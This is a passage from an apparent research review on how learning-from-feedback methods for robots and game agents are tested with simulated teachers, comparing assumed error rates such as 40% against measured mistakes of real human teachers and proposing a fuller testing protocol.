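| LUNAA | Wrong advice | One square out of 20 | No: always in the same square, with either a random or a fixed wrong move | The task's reward; in some runs, signs of hesitation | Yes: 28 people gave advice |
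| REPaIR | Wrong evaluations | 0% to 100% of states, in steps of 20 points | No: tied to particular states | The task's reward | No: an object detector taught the real robot |

The three methods with the strongest headline results were tested with errors that were mostly independent. Kessler Faulkner et al. and Scherf et al. tested with errors tied to particular states, which are harder to handle.

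### Why researchers use programs as teachers

These scripts do work that would take a person a very long time. The main comparison in the CANDERE-COACH paper tests four versions of the learner at two error rates, with ten runs of each combination. Each run has a budget of 1,000 evaluations in Cart Pole and 5,000 in Lunar Lander, so those two games alone require 480,000 evaluations. A person giving one evaluation per second would need about 133 hours.

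People also get tired or bored as they teach, and they get better at the task, so the last method they use is taught differently from the first. Celemin and Kober give this as a reason for running their largest comparison with a simulated teacher. ICREATe's optional features can be combined into 128 versions. Trying them all would take one person more than 21 hours at ten minutes each, the time participants had in their user study. The 14 participants in that study tried five versions, in random order.

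The strongest reason to use simulated teachers is that researchers can control the errors. Celemin and Kober point out that in an experiment with real users, researchers can neither set nor directly observe the rate of mistakes. They could ask people to press the wrong button 40% of the time, but deliberate errors would probably not resemble real ones. With a simulated teacher, they can change only the error rate, so any consistent difference in the results must come from the errors.

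A simulated test can show that a method fails, but success is harder to interpret. If a learner can't handle independent errors at a known rate in Cart Pole, there is little reason to try it with a human teacher.

### Why the error rate is often 40%

Celemin and Kober chose a 40% error rate, which they call very high, to see how much conflict queries would help. Neither they nor Li and colleagues present 40% as an estimate of how often people are wrong.

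At lower error rates, the methods often perform similarly. At 20% in Cart Pole and Door Key, Li and colleagues found a smaller gap between CANDERE-COACH and the baselines, because Deep COACH with the clean examples in its memory also did well. Lunar Lander was hard enough that the methods differed even at 20%, and only the full version of CANDERE-COACH reached the score that counts as a successful landing. By the information measure introduced earlier, 1,000 two-way evaluations carry as much information as about 278 correct ones at a 20% error rate, but only 29 at 40%. Most of the information left at 20% is lost by 40%, so a method that uses it better should show its advantage between those rates.

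The feedback budget also affects how methods compare. When Li and colleagues removed the limit on feedback in Cart Pole, CANDERE-COACH still learned faster than Deep COACH at a 40% error rate, but Deep COACH eventually reached almost perfect performance too.

These choices are sensible for comparing algorithms. However, the resulting gap is not a good estimate of the benefit a typical user should expect, because the researchers looked for conditions in which noise does serious damage. A user with a more careful teacher or more patience may see hardly any difference.

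### What a good result at 40% implies

At the same 40% error rate, a teacher's labels carry more information when there are more actions to choose from. The games used to test ICREATe have between two and nine actions in their standard versions. Pong has six actions but only three effects, since pressing "fire" during a rally does nothing. A wrong action chosen at random therefore has a one in five chance of moving the paddle exactly as the right one would, so at a nominal error rate of 40%, only 32% of corrections call for the wrong movement.

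Testing at a single error rate also can't show where a method starts or stops helping. REPaIR's test is unusual in covering the whole range of error rates. A test with only 40% correct feedback would have shown the method's benefit but not the harm it did with good teachers.

The most useful point on such a curve is often the one where the feedback has no errors. With accurate feedback, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 96% of the trials in *From Action Labels to Sets*, slightly more than one of CLIC's two main variants and slightly less than the other, so its drop to 34% with Gaussian noise is clearly due to the noise. HG-DAgger fell from 78% to 17%. Implicit BC never succeeded at the two-arm lifting task, even with accurate corrections, so its failure there with noisy corrections is no evidence about its robustness.

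The tests of CANDERE-COACH, ICREATe and CLIC mostly use the kind of error that each method is built to handle. This need not be deliberate, since a researcher thinking about a certain kind of error will naturally both design a remedy for it and simulate it.

CLIC's own results show how much the choice can matter. The next table gives success rates on the two-arm lifting task with three kinds of imperfect teacher.

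| Teacher | CLIC with balls | CLIC with half-spaces | Ambient Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 94.5% | 84.7% | 90.7% |
| 45° off | 98.0% | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| Corrects one arm at a time | 92.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

CLIC with balls comes first in the first two rows and last in the third. Ambient Diffusion Policy ties for first when the teacher corrects one arm at a time. The paper attributes this to the feedback fitting the method's assumption about how data become corrupted. With three runs per method, some of these gaps may be due to chance. Even so, testing only the third kind of teacher would have led to a different recommendation than testing only the first.

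The 45° test is also milder than it sounds. The simulated teacher's corrections are the right size and wrong only in direction, so the label is always closer to the right action than the learner's action was, at 77% of the original distance. A real teacher who misjudges the direction will often misjudge the size as well.

CLIC's settings also have to suit the teacher, but the same setting can suit different teachers. In a simulated assembly task, any opening angle between 90° and 120° for the cone of acceptable actions worked for both an accurate teacher and one who was 45° off. This is better evidence of practical robustness than a high score with the ideal setting, because someone with a real robot could choose an angle in this range without knowing which kind of teacher they had.

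Several of the tests also give the learner a reliable source of information, such as correct labels, a correct reward or error-free answers to its queries. A learner may well have such a source in practice, but the claim should then be that the method combines a noisy source with a reliable one. The obvious comparison is with a learner that uses only the reliable source, and Kessler Faulkner and colleagues included it.

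Finally, many of the baselines have no defence against wrong feedback. HG-DAgger, Deep COACH and Implicit BC treat every label as correct, so beating them when 40% of feedback is wrong shows that some defence is better than none, but not that the new defence is better than a simple one. For example, stopping Deep COACH's training when the budget ran out might have prevented much of its later decline.

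### Teachers with more human faults

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice* (2019) varied both how often a simulated teacher gave advice and how often that advice was wrong. Frequent advice worked better than rare advice, and even quite inaccurate advice was better than none. The two settings should be studied together, because a teacher who gives advice often gives the learner more chances to outweigh wrong advice with correct advice.

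The best-known attempt at a richer teacher is *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learners that ask which of two short clips of behaviour is better. The simulated teacher adds up the task's reward in each clip, with a discount for the earlier steps:

R = Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ·rₜ, summed over the steps t = 1 to H

It then prefers clip 1 to clip 0 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R₁ − R₀)))

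The teacher always picks the clip with the higher total when β is very large, and chooses almost at random when β is small. A γ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted, so it judges a clip mostly by how it ends. With γ at 0.9 and clips of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. Other versions of the teacher flip an answer with a fixed probability (mistakes), refuse to answer when neither clip shows anything worthwhile (skipping), or declare a tie when the totals are close.

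A teacher that makes random mistakes often contradicts itself if the learner asks again, while a short-sighted teacher with a large β gives the same wrong answer every time because it always overlooks the same good beginning. Lee and colleagues found that existing methods often did badly when the teacher gave wrong labels. Their benchmark made it easy to test each fault separately, but it can't show which faults are common in people because the researchers chose how strong to make each one.

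A simulated teacher built with a language model can make mistakes that nobody programmed. *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Werner, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM-iTeach, a teacher built with the language model Llama3-70b. Before training starts, the model reads a description of the task, breaks it into steps and writes a Python program that chooses an action for each situation. During training, the program compares the direction of its own action with that of the learner's. If they differ by less than 20°, it approves the learner's action. Otherwise, it carries out its own.

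The program is an imperfect teacher. When it controlled a simulated robot arm directly, it succeeded in 76% to 99% of attempts at four simple tasks. Its failures followed a pattern. To close a microwave, for instance, it directed the arm to the handle, although pushing any part of the door would have worked, and the arm often couldn't carry out the movements it specified. Because the code doesn't change during training, it repeats the same choice whenever the situation and the step of the plan are the same. Asking this teacher again would therefore be pointless, whereas a script that flips labels at random could give a different answer.

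Werner and colleagues compared their learners with Chisari and colleagues' published results for CEILing, which used a human teacher. After 100 training episodes, learners taught by the program succeeded in 85% of attempts on average, compared with 91% for those taught by a human. After 400 episodes, the program's learners reached 93% and matched or beat their own teacher on all four tasks. Werner and colleagues suggest that language models can teach as effectively as people. In this comparison, the program needed more episodes to reach a similar success rate, but those episodes did not take up a human teacher's time.

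LLM-iTeach has two weaknesses as a test of robustness. It discards episodes that run too long, which removes many of the teacher's failures before the learner can copy them, and nobody measured how many of the teacher's corrections were wrong. The simulated teacher's mistakes also have different causes from a person's. It has the exact position of every object but no information about their sizes, while a person sees the whole scene and has to estimate distances.

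Most simulated teachers also never react to what the learner does with their feedback. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (2022), a scripted coach guided an agent through a maze by naming points to move to, some of them wrong. The coach kept giving each wrong point for as long as the agent would have needed to reach the next one. Heavy noise hurt the agent's performance badly, but the paper concedes that this test may be unrealistically harsh, because a real teacher would probably notice that the agent was failing and correct the mistake. Simulated errors can therefore be harder to handle than human ones, as well as easier.

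Human teachers can also get frustrated, which scripted teachers never do, as Krening and Feigh (2019) point out in *Newtonian Action Advice*. They developed a learner that keeps following an instruction such as "go right" for several steps. They tested it with scripted advice, then had people train it, and measured frustration as well as reward. They also report from earlier work that people become more frustrated when an agent follows their advice only some of the time, because it seems to be ignoring them. LUNAA follows advice inconsistently in this way when it estimates that its teacher is unreliable. In simulation, a learner that rejects good advice loses only that piece of advice, but a person might stop giving advice altogether.

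### Checking a simulator against people

Researchers rarely check whether a simulated teacher behaves like a real one. A recent example comes from coding agents, which are language models that write and edit software. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a user's corrections, such as "clean up temporary files before you finish", into lasting rules for later tasks. They trained and tested it mainly with simulated users, each a language model with a private list of preferences.

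They checked the simulation on 790 moments from five AI researchers' work with such agents. The researchers had corrected the agent in 357 of these and let it continue in the other 433. At each moment, the simulator had to decide whether to object and, if so, to what. The table gives averages over the five researchers.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| When the person objected, how often did the simulator object? | 95.3% |
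| When the person stayed silent, how often did the simulator stay silent? | 94.0% |
| When the simulator objected, how often had the person objected? | 86.4% |
| When the person objected, how often did the simulator identify the same preference? | 66.8% |

The simulator was very good at predicting when people would object, but it failed to identify their preference in a third of the cases. An agent that learns from it would often get well-timed corrections about the wrong thing. Checking only the timing would not have revealed this problem.

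Even the timing result depends on how often people object. Nearly half of the moments in the check were corrections, but corrections are probably much rarer in ordinary use. If people objected at only 5% of moments, a simulator with the same two rates of agreement would make more than half of its objections when a person would have said nothing.

Zhou and colleagues also treat the person's correction as the right answer. This makes sense for preferences, since users decide what they prefer, but it would not be enough for a robot that has to hang a mug, because the person's correction can be wrong. A simulator for robustness tests has to reproduce the person's mistakes, and checking that it does requires an independent record of what the right correction would have been.

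A simulator can be useful for comparing methods without predicting every correction, as long as it ranks the methods in the right order. Teegavarapu and colleagues judged their timing rule by whether it produced the right ranking. It helps to check both the ranking and the individual corrections, because a simulator could rank a few algorithms correctly by chance, and one that predicts most corrections may still fail to reproduce the few mistakes that decide which method wins.

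### A test that would answer the objections

The following protocol would address most of the problems above, though no single experiment could show how a method will perform with every teacher. It suits tasks such as sorting objects or inserting a peg, where a planner with full knowledge of the scene can work out the right action.

1. **Record people first.** About 30 people teach a learner while the software logs every action, correction and silence, and the planner supplies the right answer afterwards. Some situations come up twice without warning. With two possible answers, people who are wrong 20% of the time through carelessness will contradict themselves in 32% of the repeats, and people who always misunderstand the same fifth of the situations never will.

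2. **Build three simulated teachers.** One makes independent errors, one repeats its errors in the same kinds of state, and one imitates the recordings. The researchers fit the third to half of the people and check it on the other half for when it steps in, what it corrects and how often it is wrong in the same places.

3. **Vary the error rate and the budget.** Each method learns without errors and with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% wrong feedback from each teacher. It does so once with a budget that is just sufficient when the feedback is perfect and once with four times as much. That makes 26 conditions. With five methods and 20 runs each, the total is 2,600 runs, which is practical only because the teacher is a program.

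4. **Include cheap defences.** The five methods are the new one, the same learner without its defence, that learner with a simple vote among the labels of similar states, the best existing robust method, and a learner that has only the clean data or the reward. All of them get the same number of attempts at tuning, on a different task.

5. **Charge for reliable information.** Clean labels, calibration and answers to queries all count towards the budget, in minutes of the teacher's time. If a method needs the error rate, it has to estimate it, or the researchers also run it with a value that is 10 percentage points too high and one that is 10 points too low.

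6. **Return to people.** A new group teaches with the new method and with the best cheap defence, in random order. If the gap between the two varies from teacher to teacher with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 34 people give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 10 points. Half of them get no explanation of one rule of the task, much as Scherf and colleagues kept the role of weight from their participants. This produces systematic errors without asking anyone to make mistakes on purpose. The researchers measure frustration as well as success, and record how often people give up.

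Before the last step, the researchers should use the results from the simulated teacher that imitates people to predict which method will win and by how much, and write that prediction down. If the prediction is wrong, they can use the recordings from that step to find where the simulator went wrong, and they need to repeat the 2,600 simulated runs with a better simulator.

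## What has been measured of real teachers' mistakes

Celemin and Kober considered real users' mistakes impossible to observe, so they measured other things when they tested ICREATe on people. The 14 participants were aged 24 to 55 and had no technical background in robotics or machine learning. Each played the game Skiing for five minutes, then trained five versions of the learner for ten minutes each, answering questionnaires after every version. They gave corrections and evaluations with a keyboard. The learner requested feedback by displaying a smiley in a window beside the game.

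One version never asked for feedback. A second asked in unfamiliar states, a third in states with contradictory feedback, and a fourth in both. The fifth also asked in both, but treated silence during an alert as approval. Participants found the version that never asked the most demanding to teach. They rated the versions that asked about contradictions best for usability and usefulness, although the differences in usability were small. Treating silence as approval produced better policies from less feedback. Participants hardly noticed this, which Celemin and Kober attribute to the game not showing them a score.

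Celemin and Kober also recorded how much feedback people gave and how well the final policies skied, but they didn't record an error rate, so the study can't show whether 40% was realistic for these 14 people. They could have made a rough estimate by comparing people's corrections with the choices of the expert policy they had already trained for the simulated Skiing tests. Some disagreements would have been harmless, because there is more than one good way down a slope, but knowing whether people disagreed with the expert 10% or 50% of the time would still have been useful.

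### Advice that can be marked right or wrong

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) chose Mountain Car, a task with a known best policy. A car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to swing back and forth to build up speed. The best policy is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving.

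Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning each taught one agent. Ten evaluated the agent's last action, and the other ten recommended its next one, left or right. They had half a second per step to press a key. Everyone first had a five-minute introduction that explained the best strategy.

The paper describes the recommendations as almost twice as accurate as the evaluations. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact figures, which it used to set up simulated teachers. The table compares these figures with those for a simulated teacher who chooses between two answers and is wrong 40% of the time. The last row uses the information measure introduced earlier.

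| | People's evaluations | People's recommended actions | Simulated teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.5% | 94.9% | 60% |
| Steps with feedback | 26.9% | 47.3% | Chosen by the researchers |
| Information per signal | under 0.001 bits | 0.71 bits | 0.029 bits |

Neither group made mistakes at the simulated rate of 40%. People who recommended actions were wrong only 5% of the time, so each recommendation carried about 24 times as much information as a signal from the simulated teacher. People who evaluated actions were wrong slightly more than half the time, so a learner that took each signal at face value could get almost nothing from their feedback. The master's thesis *Learning from Human Feedback* (Kircher, 2019) compared how well agents learned rather than how accurate the feedback was. In most of its experiments with real users, agents learned better from advice than from evaluations.

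The gap of 46 percentage points between Bignold and colleagues' two groups is almost certainly real, because their test statistic (t = 14.6) implies a standard error of about 3 points. With ten people, the accuracy of the evaluations is less certain, but it probably lies between 41% and 56%. Some of their other comparisons are much weaker. Their significance threshold, p = 0.1146, is exactly the p-value of one of their results (how well people felt the agent followed their advice).

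It's also unclear how much feedback these percentages are based on. The paper reports that participants gave advice in 9.15 steps on average. At the rates in the table, runs would last about 25 steps, but in the standard version of the task the car needs roughly a hundred steps to reach the top even when driven well. Either most people stopped early or the 9.15 is in some other unit.

The biggest limitation is that the participants knew the best strategy in advance, so the 5% error rate is for people who only had to apply a simple rule quickly. Scherf and colleagues' 28 participants, who had to advise a robot about weights they couldn't sense, gave wrong advice much more often.

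### Why the evaluations were so inaccurate

People who knew the best strategy still judged actions no better than chance, and Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay was the cause. A person has to see an action, judge it and press a key, so with steps of half a second the judgement may arrive one step late. A late recommendation usually does no harm, because the best action is usually the same as it was a step earlier. It can do harm where the car should change direction, which is where most of the wrong recommendations occurred. A late evaluation, however, is credited to the agent's next action, which may have little to do with the one the person judged, because an untrained agent chooses its actions almost at random.

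A rough calculation supports this explanation. The agent could accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing, so about a third of an untrained agent's actions are right. On average, 66% of participants' evaluations were positive. If every evaluation landed on an unrelated action, the share that turned out correct would be

0.66 × 1/3 + 0.34 × 2/3 = 45%

Once the agent had improved enough to get half of its actions right, the share would be 50%. The measured 48.5% lies between the two. People may therefore have judged most actions correctly while the software credited most of their judgements to the wrong action. People who pressed keys without looking would produce the same figures, but the other group's careful recommendations make that unlikely. Researchers could test whether the software credited the wrong action by scoring each evaluation against the previous action. Deep COACH already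 similarly credits feedback to an earlier step.

By the same calculation, the error rate would be 55% when a third of the agent's actions are right and 37% when 90% are.

In the 2021 paper, Bignold and colleagues gave their "realistic" simulated teachers the accuracy and amount of feedback measured in the human trial. This is a much better starting point than an arbitrary 40%. But the simulated teachers are equally likely to make a wrong recommendation in every state, whereas people made wrong recommendations mainly where the best action changes.

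### Praise, boredom and needless help

In the Mountain Car trial, between 57% and 100% of each person's evaluations were positive. Bignold and colleagues take this to confirm an earlier finding by Thomaz and Breazeal that people tend to reward a learning agent rather than punish it. Yet most of a beginner agent's actions are wrong, so anyone who commented accurately on every action would mostly have disapproved. The participants seem to have waited for something to praise, whereas a simulated teacher that comments at random moments gives a beginner mostly negative feedback.

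The same paper describes a study by Cakmak and Thomaz in which people became bored and frustrated when a learner asked too many questions, and some said they "turn their brain off". This is a problem for ICREATe's most favourable simulations, which assume that people answer queries about conflicting feedback without error. ICREATe's own participants, however, found the versions with alerts less demanding than the one without, perhaps because the smiley was easy to ignore and each session lasted only ten minutes. They were slightly more irritated when the learner asked about unfamiliar states as well as contradictions. Nobody checked whether their answers to alerts were more accurate than their other feedback.

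People also adjust their feedback to the learner's progress. MacGlashan and colleagues' online workers rated the same step of a virtual dog's route differently depending on how well the dog had behaved before. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) report in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that, in their earlier study, people correcting a robot by hand tended to intervene sooner when it seemed more competent, and sometimes corrected it when it needed no correction. If this is generally true, the share of needless corrections may rise as the robot improves. CLIC's simulated teacher, by contrast, stops giving feedback once the learner has mastered the task.

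Schrum and colleagues' calibration drives could also show how badly people label when they aren't in control, the problem Kelly and colleagues raised with DAgger.

### Stepping in too early or too late

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, compared when different people intervened in the same situations. They recorded a simulated robot exploring four tunnels, each with a place where it would get stuck, and showed the recordings to 27 people. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The study measured the timing of interventions relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds.

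Novices intervened significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. Only five participants counted as experienced, compared with 11 novices and 11 people in between, so the results for experts are tentative. The statistical test also treated the 108 interventions as independent, although only 27 people made them, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

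Whether an early intervention is a mistake depends on what the robot would have done without it. If a stuck robot would have freed itself, the operator has wasted some time, but a robot arm about to knock over a glass needs help before that happens. A method like RLIF penalises the step before each takeover, so it would penalise different actions with a novice watching than with an expert watching the same robot.

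Even a good model of when people intervene can't predict individual interventions well. Teegavarapu and colleagues' rule, under which people step in when progress stalls, ranked learning algorithms correctly. On recordings they had not used to tune it, the rule identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, but people intervened at only 17.5% of the moments it picked. Picking moments at random, as often as people intervened, would have been right 8.4% of the time.

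### Corrections through a robot's controls

The closest thing to an error rate for robot corrections comes from the same project. Eight people, all familiar with remote control, supervised its simulated robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues used a learned value function to compare each human action with the one the robot would have taken. The human action had the higher value in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so by this measure 30% to 48% of corrections were no improvement on what the robot was about to do.

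This comparison is probably the best empirical argument for testing methods at a 40% error rate, but it has several weaknesses. Random errors in the value estimates push the result towards 50%, so people's corrections may have been better than they look. The value function may also undervalue good alternative solutions. And a correction that is slightly worse than the robot's own action is a much milder error than the random wrong actions used in most simulations.

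Another measure suggests that the value function often underrates actions its own policy would not take, which limits how far it can be trusted. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps the task would still take after each action, and divided this by the number after the best action. The ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for human demonstrations, which would mean that the average correction tripled the remaining time. To do that, an action would have to come just before the goal or do lasting damage, such as dropping the object. Attempts lasted about 100 steps on average, and a single step in the wrong direction should add only about two steps, one to make it and one to undo it.

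Whole takeovers are probably a better unit to measure, because a brief detour affects the result less. According to the value function, the robot ended up further from the goal than it started in 30.1% of takeovers, and in 83% it made slower progress than the reference policy would have. If these estimates are roughly right, nearly a third of takeovers give the learner a series of actions that, taken together, lead away from the goal.

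Beginners would presumably do worse than these eight people at first, but they may improve quickly. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) describes a study in which people with little experience of remote control had to line up a virtual marker with a physical one. Fewer than half of their attempts succeeded in the first two runs, but by the sixth run everyone succeeded. They had become more cautious and took longer. An error rate measured at the start of a session may therefore be far too high by the end.

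How often teachers make mistakes also depends on the equipment. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), an operator who had to insert pieces in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle succeeded only about 40% of the time at the default ratio of robot movement to hand movement. When the robot moved half as far as the hand, corrections succeeded more often and took fewer attempts. When it moved twice as far, the operator reached the target area faster but overshot it and wobbled. Adjusting a setting can thus reduce a teacher's error rate without changing the learning method. According to the paper, a failed correction is harder to make up for than a failed demonstration, because an operator can discard a bad demonstration and record another but may not be able to recreate the situation that called for a correction.

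People aren't reliable judges of their own control errors either, so asking teachers how often they were wrong is a poor substitute for measuring it. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) presents software that scores each demonstration and tells the operator what went wrong. In a pilot study, success rates ranged from 53% to 93%, even though an attempt with three errors counted as a success. The paper concludes that novices find it hard to diagnose complex problems without such guidance.

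Other recent studies measure effort or experience instead. Ai and colleagues had three operators with different levels of experience teach a robot to hang a mug, with 75 attempts each. In the first round, one operator was in control 34.6% of the time and the other two about 16% each. All three shares fell over the next two rounds. Without a record of which takeovers were necessary, we can't tell whether that operator had a worse robot or just took over more readily.

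*BlenDAgger* (2026) compares ordinary takeovers with a system that blends the operator's commands with the robot's. Fourteen non-experts corrected a real robot both ways and then rated the experience, including whether they had known when the robot needed correcting. The researchers retrained the robot on an expert's data between rounds so that it would behave the same for everyone. The ratings are useful for designing controls, but the study can't show what a robot would have learned from the participants.

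### When a mistake can be measured

The simplest case is a task with one known right action in each state. That action can come from a fixed rule, as in Mountain Car, or from a planner given the location of every object.

If nobody knows the right action, researchers can still estimate a teacher's minimum error rate by presenting the same situation twice. If there is only one right answer, the average error rate is at least half the rate at which the teacher's two answers disagree. For the medical experts in Guan and colleagues' study, that means at least 15% of their grades were wrong. This method doesn't give an upper limit, because a teacher can make the same mistake both times.

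An expert can also review recordings, without the time pressure the teacher was under. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, an expert judged from the camera feed whether the markers lined up. Individual corrections are harder to review, because the reviewer may share the teacher's misconceptions, and knowing that an attempt failed can make the corrections before the failure look worse than they were.

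In a simulator, researchers can run the same situation with and without the correction and compare the results. In their tunnels, Jiang and colleagues continued the simulation from each person's intervention and compared the area the robot explored with the area it explored when nobody helped. This comparison requires a measure of success but no list of right actions, so it also works when several actions are good.

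This method needs many runs when tasks are long, because one correction among hundreds of actions usually changes the outcome very little. If a correction raises the chance of success from 70% to 75%, researchers need about 1,250 runs with the correction and 1,250 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fast simulator can do this for a sample of corrections. It isn't feasible on a real robot, because someone would have to put every object back in exactly the same place before each run.

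When people disagree about the goal, there may be no error to measure. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded clips of behaviour and often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores on the task's reward. Simulated raters didn't do this. The paper suggests that the people's ratings reflect preferences that the reward doesn't capture, but careless rating could also produce this pattern. Having people rate some clips twice would help separate these explanations, because a stable preference should produce similar ratings both times.

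### Judging teachers by the policies they produce

If individual actions are too hard to score, researchers can still test the policy that a person's teaching produces. In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) asked 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI, to teach a car to drive in a racing game. Participants practised with a gamepad for about four minutes on average, recorded demonstrations, watched the trained car drive and added more demonstrations where they saw a need. They decided when to stop, and could earn a bonus of up to $5 if the car was fast.

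Half of the participants trained an ordinary neural network. The other half could also give written instructions, such as to stay on the road or slow down at turns. A language model used these instructions to write the policy's structure, which determined what information the car used and how. The demonstrations then set the policy's weights.

On the training track, the two groups' cars were about equally fast, with average speeds of 51.5 with instructions and 49.6 without. In less familiar conditions, the cars taught with instructions were clearly faster, by about 8 points on new tracks and from awkward starting positions, and by 11 points when the researchers added random disturbances to the cars' actions. Their teachers had also recorded 44% less demonstration data.

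These results show that a teacher can demonstrate the right action every time and still leave out situations that the learner will need later, a mistake that an error rate doesn't measure. People stopped teaching when the car drove well on the track in front of them, and by that standard the two groups did equally well. The groups also made similar predictions about how their cars would do on new tracks, but one group's cars did much better there.

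We learn less from the experiment about how well the method tolerates bad demonstrations, because nobody counted them and the language model contributed driving knowledge of its own. That knowledge wasn't enough by itself, since policies the language model structured without anyone's instructions did worse. Some participants couldn't reliably finish a lap, so they recorded separate stretches of the track.

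Zhu and colleagues also excluded one participant whose result was more than three standard deviations from the average. That person's car averaged a speed of 7.3, slightly slower than a car that only steers left. Removing an outlier is common practice, but a system meant for the general public will also have to work with teachers like this one.
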